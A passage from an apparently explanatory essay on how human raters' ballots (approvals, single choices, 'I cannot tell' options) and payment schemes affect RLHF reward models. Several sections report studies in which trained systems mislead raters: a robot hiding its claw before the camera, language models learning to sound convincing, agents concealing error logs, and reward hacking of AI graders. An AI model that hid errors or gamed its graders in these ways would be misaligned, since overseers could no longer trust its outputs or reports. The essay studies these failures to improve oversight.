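An approval ballot doesn't force raters to turn a marginal preference into a choice, but approvals can be unstable too. In the threshold model from the previous section, the chance of approval depends on how far an output's quality is above or below the rater's acceptability threshold. Suppose two outputs are equally good and both are 3 points above the threshold. A rater who has to pick one will pick the same one again only half the time, but will give the same approval judgment on each output 91% of the time. If one output is instead exactly at the threshold and the other is 3 points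 better, the rater will repeat the single choice 91% of the time, but will repeat the approval judgment on the weaker output only half the time.

Approvals should therefore be more reliable when outputs are clearly good or clearly bad but hard to tell apart, and single choices should be more reliable when the outputs differ clearly but one is borderline.

### A trial at equal cost

A direct trial would have raters judge the same sets of four outputs in different formats, then train a reward model on each group's ratings. It would assign raters at random to one of three groups:

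- **Single choice:** pick the best output.
- **Approvals:** press "acceptable" or "not acceptable" beside each output.
- **Approvals and a favourite:** do the same, then pick the best of the approved outputs.

The approval groups use separate buttons so that raters can't leave an output unrated. The third group would show whether one extra click is a low-effort way to learn which acceptable output is best.

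All the reward models should start from the same language model. The researchers should first convert every group's ratings into preference pairs and use the same loss, so that any difference comes from the ballots. They could then train another model on the approvals as separate labels, which would preserve whether raters found an output good enough. Several training runs for each format would show how much the results vary by chance.

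**Cost** should be measured as total paid time, including instructions, practice, gold questions and ballots researchers later discard. If a single choice takes 60 seconds and a set of approvals takes 75, then 100 hours yields 6,000 single choices or 4,800 sets of approvals. These times are illustrative. Guerdan and colleagues call for more research on how much work response sets take. The trial should also compare several budgets, since approvals may help most when ratings are scarce.

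The main outcome should be the quality of the outputs that each reward model selects when choosing the best of 16 for each new prompt. Predicting other raters' ballots would be a poor main outcome, because a model trained on approvals would have an advantage in predicting approvals, and the same goes for single choices. If one format's reward model selects better outputs, the researchers could use it to train a language model and check whether the advantage remains.

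Experts would then compare the selected outputs without knowing which reward model chose them. They should have enough time and reference material to check facts and run code. For each pair, they would report which output is better and whether each is acceptable, so that the test doesn't favour either format. They should also repeat some comparisons a few days later to show how much of any difference could be due to their own inconsistency.

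If experts preferred one format's outputs 55% of the time, the researchers would need about 780 comparisons with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Some of the prompts should have answers that a computer can check, such as programming tasks with hidden tests. The researchers could then measure whether a format makes the selected outputs more correct, even if the experts disagree about which they prefer.

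## What happens when raters cannot tell which outputs are good?

Experts with plenty of time could judge a trial like that one, but most raters have less knowledge and less time. When they realise that they can't tell a good output from a bad one, an approval ballot lets them report that doubt. It doesn't help when they overlook a fault and feel sure of the wrong answer, because they then have no reason to mark a second option.

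### Two experts and eight non-experts

Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the days between two dates, and ten raters see two candidates. Program X is plain and correct. Program Y comes with a fluent explanation but treats 1900 as a leap year, so some of its counts are off by one day. Two raters are experts and spot the error, but the other eight can't follow the code.

| What the eight non-experts believe | Single choices, X / Y | Approvals, X / Y |
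|---|---|---|
| Either could be correct, but Y reads better | 2 / 8 | 10 / 8 |
| Y is certainly correct | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |

The single choices are the same in both rows, so they don't show whether the non-experts are unsure or mistaken. The approvals differ, but approval voting selects the right program only if the non-experts recognise that they are unsure.

Raters who mark both programs add one vote to each, so they don't affect which one wins. X therefore wins whenever the experts outnumber the raters who are sure of Y. If two of the eight non-experts were sure of Y, the programs would tie at eight approvals each. If three were sure, Y would win 8 to 7. A larger panel with the same mix of people would give the same result, because the non-experts all make the same mistake.

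### From ballots to training data

Even when the non-experts mark both programs and X wins, Y still has 80% approval. If the developer trains on good/bad labels, Y gets eight good labels and two bad. Under the simplest loss for such labels, the best-fitting score for Y is ln(8/2), or about 1.4, where 0 means an output is as likely to be good as bad. X scores higher, but a model that can't yet write programs like X will learn to write programs like Y.

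Preference pairs avoid this. The non-experts approved both programs, so their ballots yield no pairs. The experts' ballots yield two pairs in which X beats Y. Forced single choices would have added eight pairs in which Y beats X.

However, the developer gets training data from only two of the ten raters. If three raters see each prompt and one rater in five is an expert, no expert will see about 51% of the prompts. Those prompts yield no pairs if all three raters are unsure.

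The good and bad labels go wrong because the non-experts used approval to mean "could be correct" and the developer stored it as "acceptable". Under the first instruction, raters approve more answers the less they know. If a question is so obscure that nobody on the panel can rule out any answer, every answer gets 100% approval, more than Y got from a panel with two experts. If the developer stored those approvals as "acceptable", the answers that nobody could check would become the best-rated examples in the dataset, and training would reward the model for making claims that raters can't check.

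The partial-label loss described earlier doesn't have this problem, since a ballot that approves every possible answer has no effect on it. The developer needs to keep the instruction with each ballot to choose the right loss.

### How often raters notice their own errors

Raters often feel no less sure when they are likely to be wrong, so approvals help less than they could. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the logic of online comments, and their confidence stayed about the same whether or not a comment contained a fallacy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be good, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

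Experts miss faults too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

### When training exploits what raters miss

When raters miss a flaw, it does more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model can learn to produce that flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which people compared video clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object. The clips showed only one angle, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

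In the best-known experiment with language models, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, now long outdated, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

After the model was trained, people judged its outputs correct more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. People accepted wrong programs 48% of the time, up from 30% before training. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one setup and from 47% to 70% in another.

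In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and it never gave the reward model the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. After they fixed these problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. But the original figures probably exaggerate how much this happens in ordinary training.

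The study also can't show how many of the misled raters had doubts. Raters who judged programs could report 50% confidence, but Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged this. They paid $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea whether a program was correct could therefore expect an average of $5 from claiming to be certain and $2 from admitting doubt.

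Other failures occur because raters see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log a rater reads. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it and hid the failure. A rater who usually assumes the agent skipped it will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

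Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for an agent making its work look better than it is. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent does something worse for the user, such as filling the log with unwanted detail, to convince a sceptical rater that it did the work. They prove that if what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, an agent that is optimal according to the rater's feedback but not actually optimal must do at least one of the two. In simulations, training that accounted for exactly what the rater saw and believed found the best behaviour in three of four cases, one of them by luck.

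*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of showing the reward model only what the rater saw. If the reward model is also given the error message that was hidden from the rater, it would learn from the rater's approval that people like runs with hidden errors.

Newer studies suggest that these problems also occur outside the early experiments. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing beliefs became substantially more likely to use misaligned tactics. Rewards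 that also depended on how the model persuaded, combined with explicit guidance and a better starting model, made it both better behaved and more persuasive.

AI graders have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two of them to train models on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and its scores rose sharply during training while the panel's scores levelled off. The stronger grader agreed 92% of the time, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

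In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented this. Correct answers for a small share of prompts may therefore protect training even when checking most outputs is impractical, though this result comes from an AI evaluator on reasoning problems.

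### An "I cannot tell" button

When raters know they cannot tell which outputs are good, the simplest remedy is the third button suggested earlier for undecided raters. If the eight non-experts press "I cannot tell" for both programs, X has two approvals from two verdicts and Y has none. The developer should report the eight undecided raters separately. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) counts each "neutral" answer to questions about how to act as half a vote, but doing the same here would give X 60% and Y 40%, which hides the experts' agreement.

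People seem more likely to give no answer when a task is hard, if they have that option. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) analyses 2,999 consumer complaints that ten people sorted by product, with the option of giving no answer. They gave no answer for 2.8% of the complaints that were easiest for a classifier and 17.3% of those that were hardest. But the rate also varied between people, from about 3% to 25%, so a skipped item may reflect the rater's caution more than the item's difficulty.

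LLM judges may use the option less well. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models about preferences that the information given didn't settle. Without an explicit option to express uncertainty, the models made hidden assumptions, such as breaking ties alphabetically. Adding the option solved this only in some settings, apparently because the models didn't always recognise that the question had no definite answer.

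Developers can also make an "unsure" option useless by penalising raters who choose it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, let raters choose "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and counted it as an error. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but in collecting training data it would discourage raters from admitting doubt. Developers should send the uncertain items to someone who can judge them, because discarding them would remove the hardest cases from training.

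### Sending hard items to someone else

Jain and colleagues tested a version of this with an AI fact-checker. It checked each of 1,918 AI-written sentences up to 50 times, and they measured its confidence as the share of checks that agreed. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of human raters.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences sent to people |
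|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People alone | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| AI and people combined | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

The combination did better than either alone, although the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them, more than half, never reached a person because the AI's confidence was high. Like approval ballots, routing by confidence catches errors only when the rater is unsure. A developer could find some of the others by also having people check a random sample of confident verdicts.

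Finding qualified raters can also be difficult. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other online workers and 80.8% for a group of local students. Gold questions on the subject, which have known answers, are a safer way to select experts than asking people whether they are experts.

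Even experts may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Their agreement on the rating factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach, but they differed, for instance, in whether they put safety or keeping the person engaged first. Three people can't represent a profession, but their ratings differed because they had different standards, and asking more psychiatrists would not have changed that.

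### Helping raters check

A rater who can't judge an output unaided may be able to do so with better tools. Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of AI help on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
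| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | significantly worse than with no help |

Of the kinds of help raters received, only search results and quotations improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The combined system's accuracy rose to 91.3% with raters who had this help, though some of them had also practiced in earlier rounds. After more practice, raters became so accurate on their own that search results and quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

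Bonuses were less effective. Raters without AI help could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but their accuracy on these sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. The payment rules described earlier give raters a reason to report their doubts, but they can't make raters notice faults they don't know how to find.

AI help can lead raters who know they are unsure to make errors they don't notice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. A non-expert who would have approved two outputs might approve only the one an AI recommends. Developers should therefore collect the ballot before showing any AI verdict, or show raters only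 the evidence.

### Whose judgment does an approval express?

All these remedies assume that raters' judgments can be right or wrong. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, supply evidence about facts or a community's standards, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. An approval means something different in each role, and so does a fault that two experts noticed and eight other raters missed.

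| Role | Meaning of an approval | Suitable raters | What to do about the missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | "The developer would accept this" | people who judge as the developer would | the developer can overrule the eight |
| Evidence about a fact | "This could be correct, as far as I know" | people who know the subject | rely on the experts |
| Evidence about community standards | "People in this community would accept this" | a representative sample | find out whether people would still accept it if they knew |
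| Authority | "The system should be allowed to do this" | a random, representative group | tell all ten about the fault and ask again |

The developer needs ratings of the day-counting programs only as evidence about a fact, so it can ignore what the eight non-experts thought of Y. But if the raters have the authority to decide a question, such as whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy, the developer can't replace them with experts just because they lack information. It has to inform them and let them decide.

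Raters also need to know whose standard to apply. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But raters were instructed to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told by whose standard. A rater who presses "I cannot tell" under such instructions may be unsure whether a claim is true, which an expert could help with, or whose idea of harm to apply, which only the developer can settle.

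The psychiatrists' disagreement is partly of this second kind. Research might show which responses help people in a crisis, and experts could then supply that evidence. But where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the question, Coyne argues that raters' judgments can't serve as evidence. The developer then has to choose an approach and take responsibility for it, or give the decision to a representative group.

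## What happens when raters' interests differ from the developer's?

Raters sometimes know which outputs are good but report something else. They may want to finish quickly, to earn a bonus by agreeing with the developer, or to push the model towards their own views. Approval ballots and forced single choices differ in how easily raters can do each.

### Saving effort

A hurried rater on flat pay can pick at random in a forced single choice or approve everything on an approval ballot. Approving everything is easy to defend because the outputs might all be acceptable, or the rater might not know which is right.

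Approving every output is easier to detect than picking at random, because the pattern is visible in the rater's own ballots. If a careful rater approves all four outputs on 10% of unrelated prompts, the chance of doing so on five in a row is 1 in 100,000. A random pick looks like any other pick, so the developer has to compare it with someone else's judgment. If careful raters agree with an expert on 70% of pairwise comparisons and raters who pick at random agree on 50%, the developer needs about 60 checked comparisons to tell them apart with a 5% chance of misclassifying either kind of rater.

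Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Humans Help LLMs* that careless work is easier to detect when it follows a fixed pattern. A rater who always presses the first button is easy to spot once the developer shuffles the outputs. But a rater who marks two random outputs on every ballot seems to have partial knowledge, so the developer needs outside checks for approvals too.

Full ballots, which approve every output, also damage a ranking less than random picks do. A full ballot yields no preference pairs, whereas random picks yield pairs that are wrong half the time on average. Full ballots do more harm if the developer trains on good/bad labels. If three of ten raters approve everything, an output that the other seven all reject still gets 30% approval.

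### Checking raters when tastes differ

Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse how a developer can check pairwise choices that have no correct answer. In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with some probability and otherwise picks one of the two at random.

Checking raters against an expert works poorly when tastes differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and the rater and the expert are both ordinary members of this population. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for someone who answers at random. Researchers who examined four preference datasets found that, for three of them, a reasonably reliable assessment of one rater would take 100 to 500 checked comparisons, even if the checker knew what share of people preferred each response. They point out that a company that could afford this could have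 the experts do the labelling.

One proposal is to show raters some of the same pairs twice. Careful raters usually repeat their answer, while raters who choose at random repeat it half the time. In the calculations supporting the proposal, this worked better than expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where opinion was evenly divided.

However, the method relies on careless raters being inconsistent. Someone who always picks the longer response or approves everything would pass with a perfect score. For approvals, the developer could instead measure how far a rater's matches with their own earlier verdicts exceed the number expected by chance. A rater who approves half of all outputs would match 50% of the time by chance, one who approves 90% would match 82% of the time, and one who approves everything would match 100% of the time. A rater who approves everything would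 therefore get no credit, because their matches could never exceed chance.

### Pleasing the checker

A bonus for agreeing with an expert gives raters a reason to predict the expert's choice. In the 70/30 example, a careful rater who prefers B agrees with the expert 30% of the time, but could agree 70% of the time by picking A. If every rater learned to do this, the developer would see unanimous support for A.

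The same happens when a gold question records the developer's taste, as with the birthday messages. With approval ballots, raters would also learn to predict the developer's threshold for acceptability. That is useful if their job is to apply the developer's judgment to more outputs, but the ballots would no longer measure what other people find acceptable.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold questions that have near-certain answers and look like the other questions. If opinion on a question is split 50/50, the developer can't tell a thoughtful answer from a random one. Near-certain answers also make it less of a problem if raters try to please the checker, because the rater and the developer already agree.

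They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Each person picked the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the other seven. The remaining 45 saw the same gold questions with an added line telling them which response to select.

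| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | Accuracy on the other seven, if at least one was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Stated the answer | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of gold question separated better raters from worse ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking ones did this better, but with 45 people per group and seven questions each, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. They also offered everyone the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

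If gold questions all have near-certain answers, the contested questions go unchecked, and raters may learn to save their effort for questions that look easy. For approvals, a developer could build gold ballots with one clearly good output, one clearly bad output and two in between, and pay only for the verdicts on the first two. A rater who approved everything or rejected everything would be right on only one of those two, and nobody would gain by guessing the developer's opinion of the in-between outputs.

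### Threshold bonuses and proportional pay

After choosing how to check raters, a developer must decide how the results affect their pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold, such as agreement on 80 of 100 checks, with pay that rises in proportion to the rate of agreement. Their benchmark is a developer who can observe each rater's quality directly. A real developer does worse because check results depend partly on luck, and raters who dislike risk need extra pay to accept it.

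With n checks, the loss from a threshold bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and the loss from proportional pay shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the first loss to about 44% of its original size and the second to 25%. No payment scheme shrinks the loss faster than proportional pay. These rates hold when there are many checks, so they don't determine which scheme is better when there are few.

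The threshold does worse because raters respond to it. With more checks, luck matters less, so raters can aim closer to the threshold and still expect to pass. They save effort but keep missing the bonus fairly often through bad luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues find the same rate for a broader class of quality measures, though they note that a threshold gives the developer clearer control over the quality raters choose.

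Both studies concern pairwise choices, but the result for proportional pay also covers graded scores. A developer could therefore pay raters in proportion to their share of correct verdicts on the gold ballots described above. The payment rules covered earlier work better for questions with one known answer.

### Paying raters by comparing them with one another

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that base each rater's pay on other raters' answers, so they need no gold questions. Paying for simple agreement would fail, because raters could all choose the first option every time and still be paid. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid this by combining a bonus for matching one rater with a penalty for matching another.

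Suppose a rater reports that A beats B. The rater gains $1 if a second rater reports that C beats B, and loses $1 if a third reports that C beats A. Someone who found A better than B has reason to think A is strong and B is weak, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the honest report earns 20 cents on average and the opposite report loses 20 cents. If everyone always picks the first response shown, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

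Chen, Feng and Yu prove that each rater does best by answering honestly when the others do. If all raters use the same strategy, honesty pays the most, tied only with reversing every answer. They checked the payment rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. However, nobody was trying to earn the payments, and the researchers had chosen a fairly uniform group to fit the theory.

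The rule also works for approvals, because it applies to any yes-or-no question on which one peer is more likely than another to share the rater's honest answer, whether that answer is yes or no. The second rater can judge the same output as the first, and the third can judge an unrelated one. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and 80% of raters approve each good output while 20% approve each of the others. An honest rater then matches the second rater 68% of the time and the third 50% of the time, for an average gain of 18 cents. A rater who approves everything matches each of them 50% of the time and earns nothing on average.

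This requires raters to have similar standards. Suppose a strict rater dislikes a mediocre output but knows that 70% of others would approve it. On average, approving it earns 20 cents, while honestly rejecting it loses 20. Raters may therefore have to predict one another's opinions instead of the developer's. Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that polarised preferences can make their rule fail, and suggest using it for questions where people widely agree on the ranking.

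Raters could also agree on something irrelevant. If they all approved only outputs of above-average length, their verdicts on the same output would always match, and they would earn about 50 cents per verdict without reading the outputs. A few gold questions with short good outputs and long bad ones would expose this.

### Approving only a favourite

The payment rules so far assume that raters care about money. Chen, Feng and Yu explicitly leave out raters who want to distort the ranking. For example, a rater who cares how a chatbot handles politics might give up a bonus to influence it.

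Suppose raters vote on three answers to a political question, A, B and C, and the chatbot will use the one with the most approvals. One rater values A at 10, B at 7 and C at 0, and finds both A and B acceptable. The table shows the value this rater gets from each of two ballots, with ties broken at random.

| Other raters' approvals (A / B / C) | Approve A and B | Approve only A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 / 2 | A and B tie, average value 8.5 | A wins, value 10 |
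| 2 / 5 / 5 | B wins, value 7 | B and C tie, average value 3.5 |

A rater who prefers A to B and B to C does best by hiding their approval of B when the contest is between A and B. When it is between B and C, approving B helps keep C from winning. If a rater marks only A, the developer can't tell whether they find B unacceptable or approve of it but want A to win.

A forced single choice can distort the rater's report more than an approval ballot can. If the other raters cast 2 votes for A, 5 for B and 5 for C, this rater does best by voting for B, and the developer doesn't learn that the rater prefers A. On an approval ballot, raters never have to leave out their favourite, because an extra approval can only help it win.

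Approval voting is immune to this kind of strategy when each rater sees every option as either good or bad, with no preference among the good ones or among the bad ones. Approving a good option may take the win from a bad one, which helps the rater, or from another good one, which makes no difference. Approving a bad option can never help. The rater therefore does best by approving all the good options and no others, however other raters vote. This assumption about preferences may be realistic when raters judge whether an output is safe to show a child, but it is less realistic for political answers.

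Pairwise comparisons allow another tactic. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that training on these comparisons can act like a Borda count, which can reward misreporting. A rater who wants A to beat B can falsely report preferring C to B, while still reporting that A beats C. On an approval ballot, the rater can place C above B only by approving C, and then cannot also place A above C.

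### Training that resists steering

Steering is harder to prevent when a reward model applies raters' answers to new prompts. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. One values only one feature, such as friendliness, and the other values only a second feature, such as detail.

| Response | Friendliness | Detail | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
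|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If training maximises the raters' total benefit, it selects X. But the first rater can pretend to dislike detail by consistently choosing less detailed responses. If this pretended dislike is as strong as the second rater's liking for detail, the two cancel out and training selects Y. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls to zero.

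A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. But with k raters, any strategyproof method can also end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total benefit, or 10% with ten raters. According to a classic theorem about voting, such a method must in effect always follow one fixed person or always choose between two fixed outcomes, and either can be terrible for most raters. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

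Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and use the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. If three raters value detail at 0, 0.8 and 1, the median is 0.8. If the first rater claims −1 instead, the median stays at 0.8, but the average falls from 0.6 to about 0.27. The possible gain from lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The guarantees assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Accuracy can suffer even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing, because the guaranteed limit on the model's shortfall loosens as the number of raters grows.

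Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get full strategyproofness by ignoring how strong preferences are. For each query, people vote only on which of two responses they prefer, so they can't gain by exaggerating. But a majority with a mild preference can then overrule a minority with a strong one. If six people prefer one response by 1 point each, and four prefer the other by 5 points each, the vote picks the first, although the second has a total benefit 14 points higher. Following one person chosen at random is also strategyproof, since each person's answers matter only if that person is chosen.

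If the developer can check raters' reports later, it can give accurate raters more influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who report on matters such as traffic and may exaggerate to gain influence. Their method gives workers more weight after road sensors confirm their reports. They prove that it keeps workers honest and that its average shortfall against always relying on the most accurate worker shrinks towards zero over time. If the system uses the median report instead, the shortfall can persist however long it runs. The method suits questions of fact, because no sensor can confirm a judgment about political answers.

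### Steering by whoever assigns the raters

The person who assigns the work may have an agenda too. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give the example of Alice, who tends to judge health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to judge political answers unsafe. Giving Alice a health answer and Bob a political one makes unsafe verdicts more likely than swapping the two, even though both judge honestly and do the same amount of work.

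The researchers simulated this with existing ratings, using each person's past judgments to choose their assignments. On four sets of conversations, they chose assignments to make the trained model flag more responses as unsafe. The share flagged rose by 5 to 63 percentage points, though one of the smaller increases could be due to chance. For ratings of road hazards in videos, they could raise or lower the scores.

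Approval ballots are open to the same problem because raters have different thresholds for approval. Someone could send one company's outputs to lenient raters and a competitor's to strict ones. Assigning some of the work by a rule that ignored past judgments reduced the steering in the video task. A developer could go further and assign all the work at random.

### Users as raters

Users who rate outputs while using a product usually aren't paid, so they have no bonus to earn. They also know what they wanted from their own prompts. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. But users may click either one just to continue, and the developer can't easily insert gold questions or ask for the same judgment twice, as Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators*.

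Cai and Li suggest generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, a user who clicks at random will pick it 50% of the time, and one who pays attention half the time will pick it 60%. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices and trains only on the more attentive users' answers. In their experiments, this filtering improved the trained models.

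It takes about 60 comparisons to tell a user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time from one who picks at random, and many users will never make that many. The simpler version of the method also assumes that all attentive users favour the stronger model equally often. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers could therefore look inattentive, and the developer would then discard votes that reflect a real difference in taste.

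With approvals, the developer could compare how often a user approves each model's responses. Users who approve everything would show no difference and be excluded from the comparison. Attentive users who find both models good enough would also be excluded, because their approval rates might differ only slightly, such as 95% for one model and 90% for the other. A forced single choice makes these users reveal which response they prefer, so it works better for this check.

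Filtering out inattentive raters doesn't help when attentive users want something the developer doesn't. A user who asks for help with a scam may read both responses closely and honestly approve only the one that explains how to do it.
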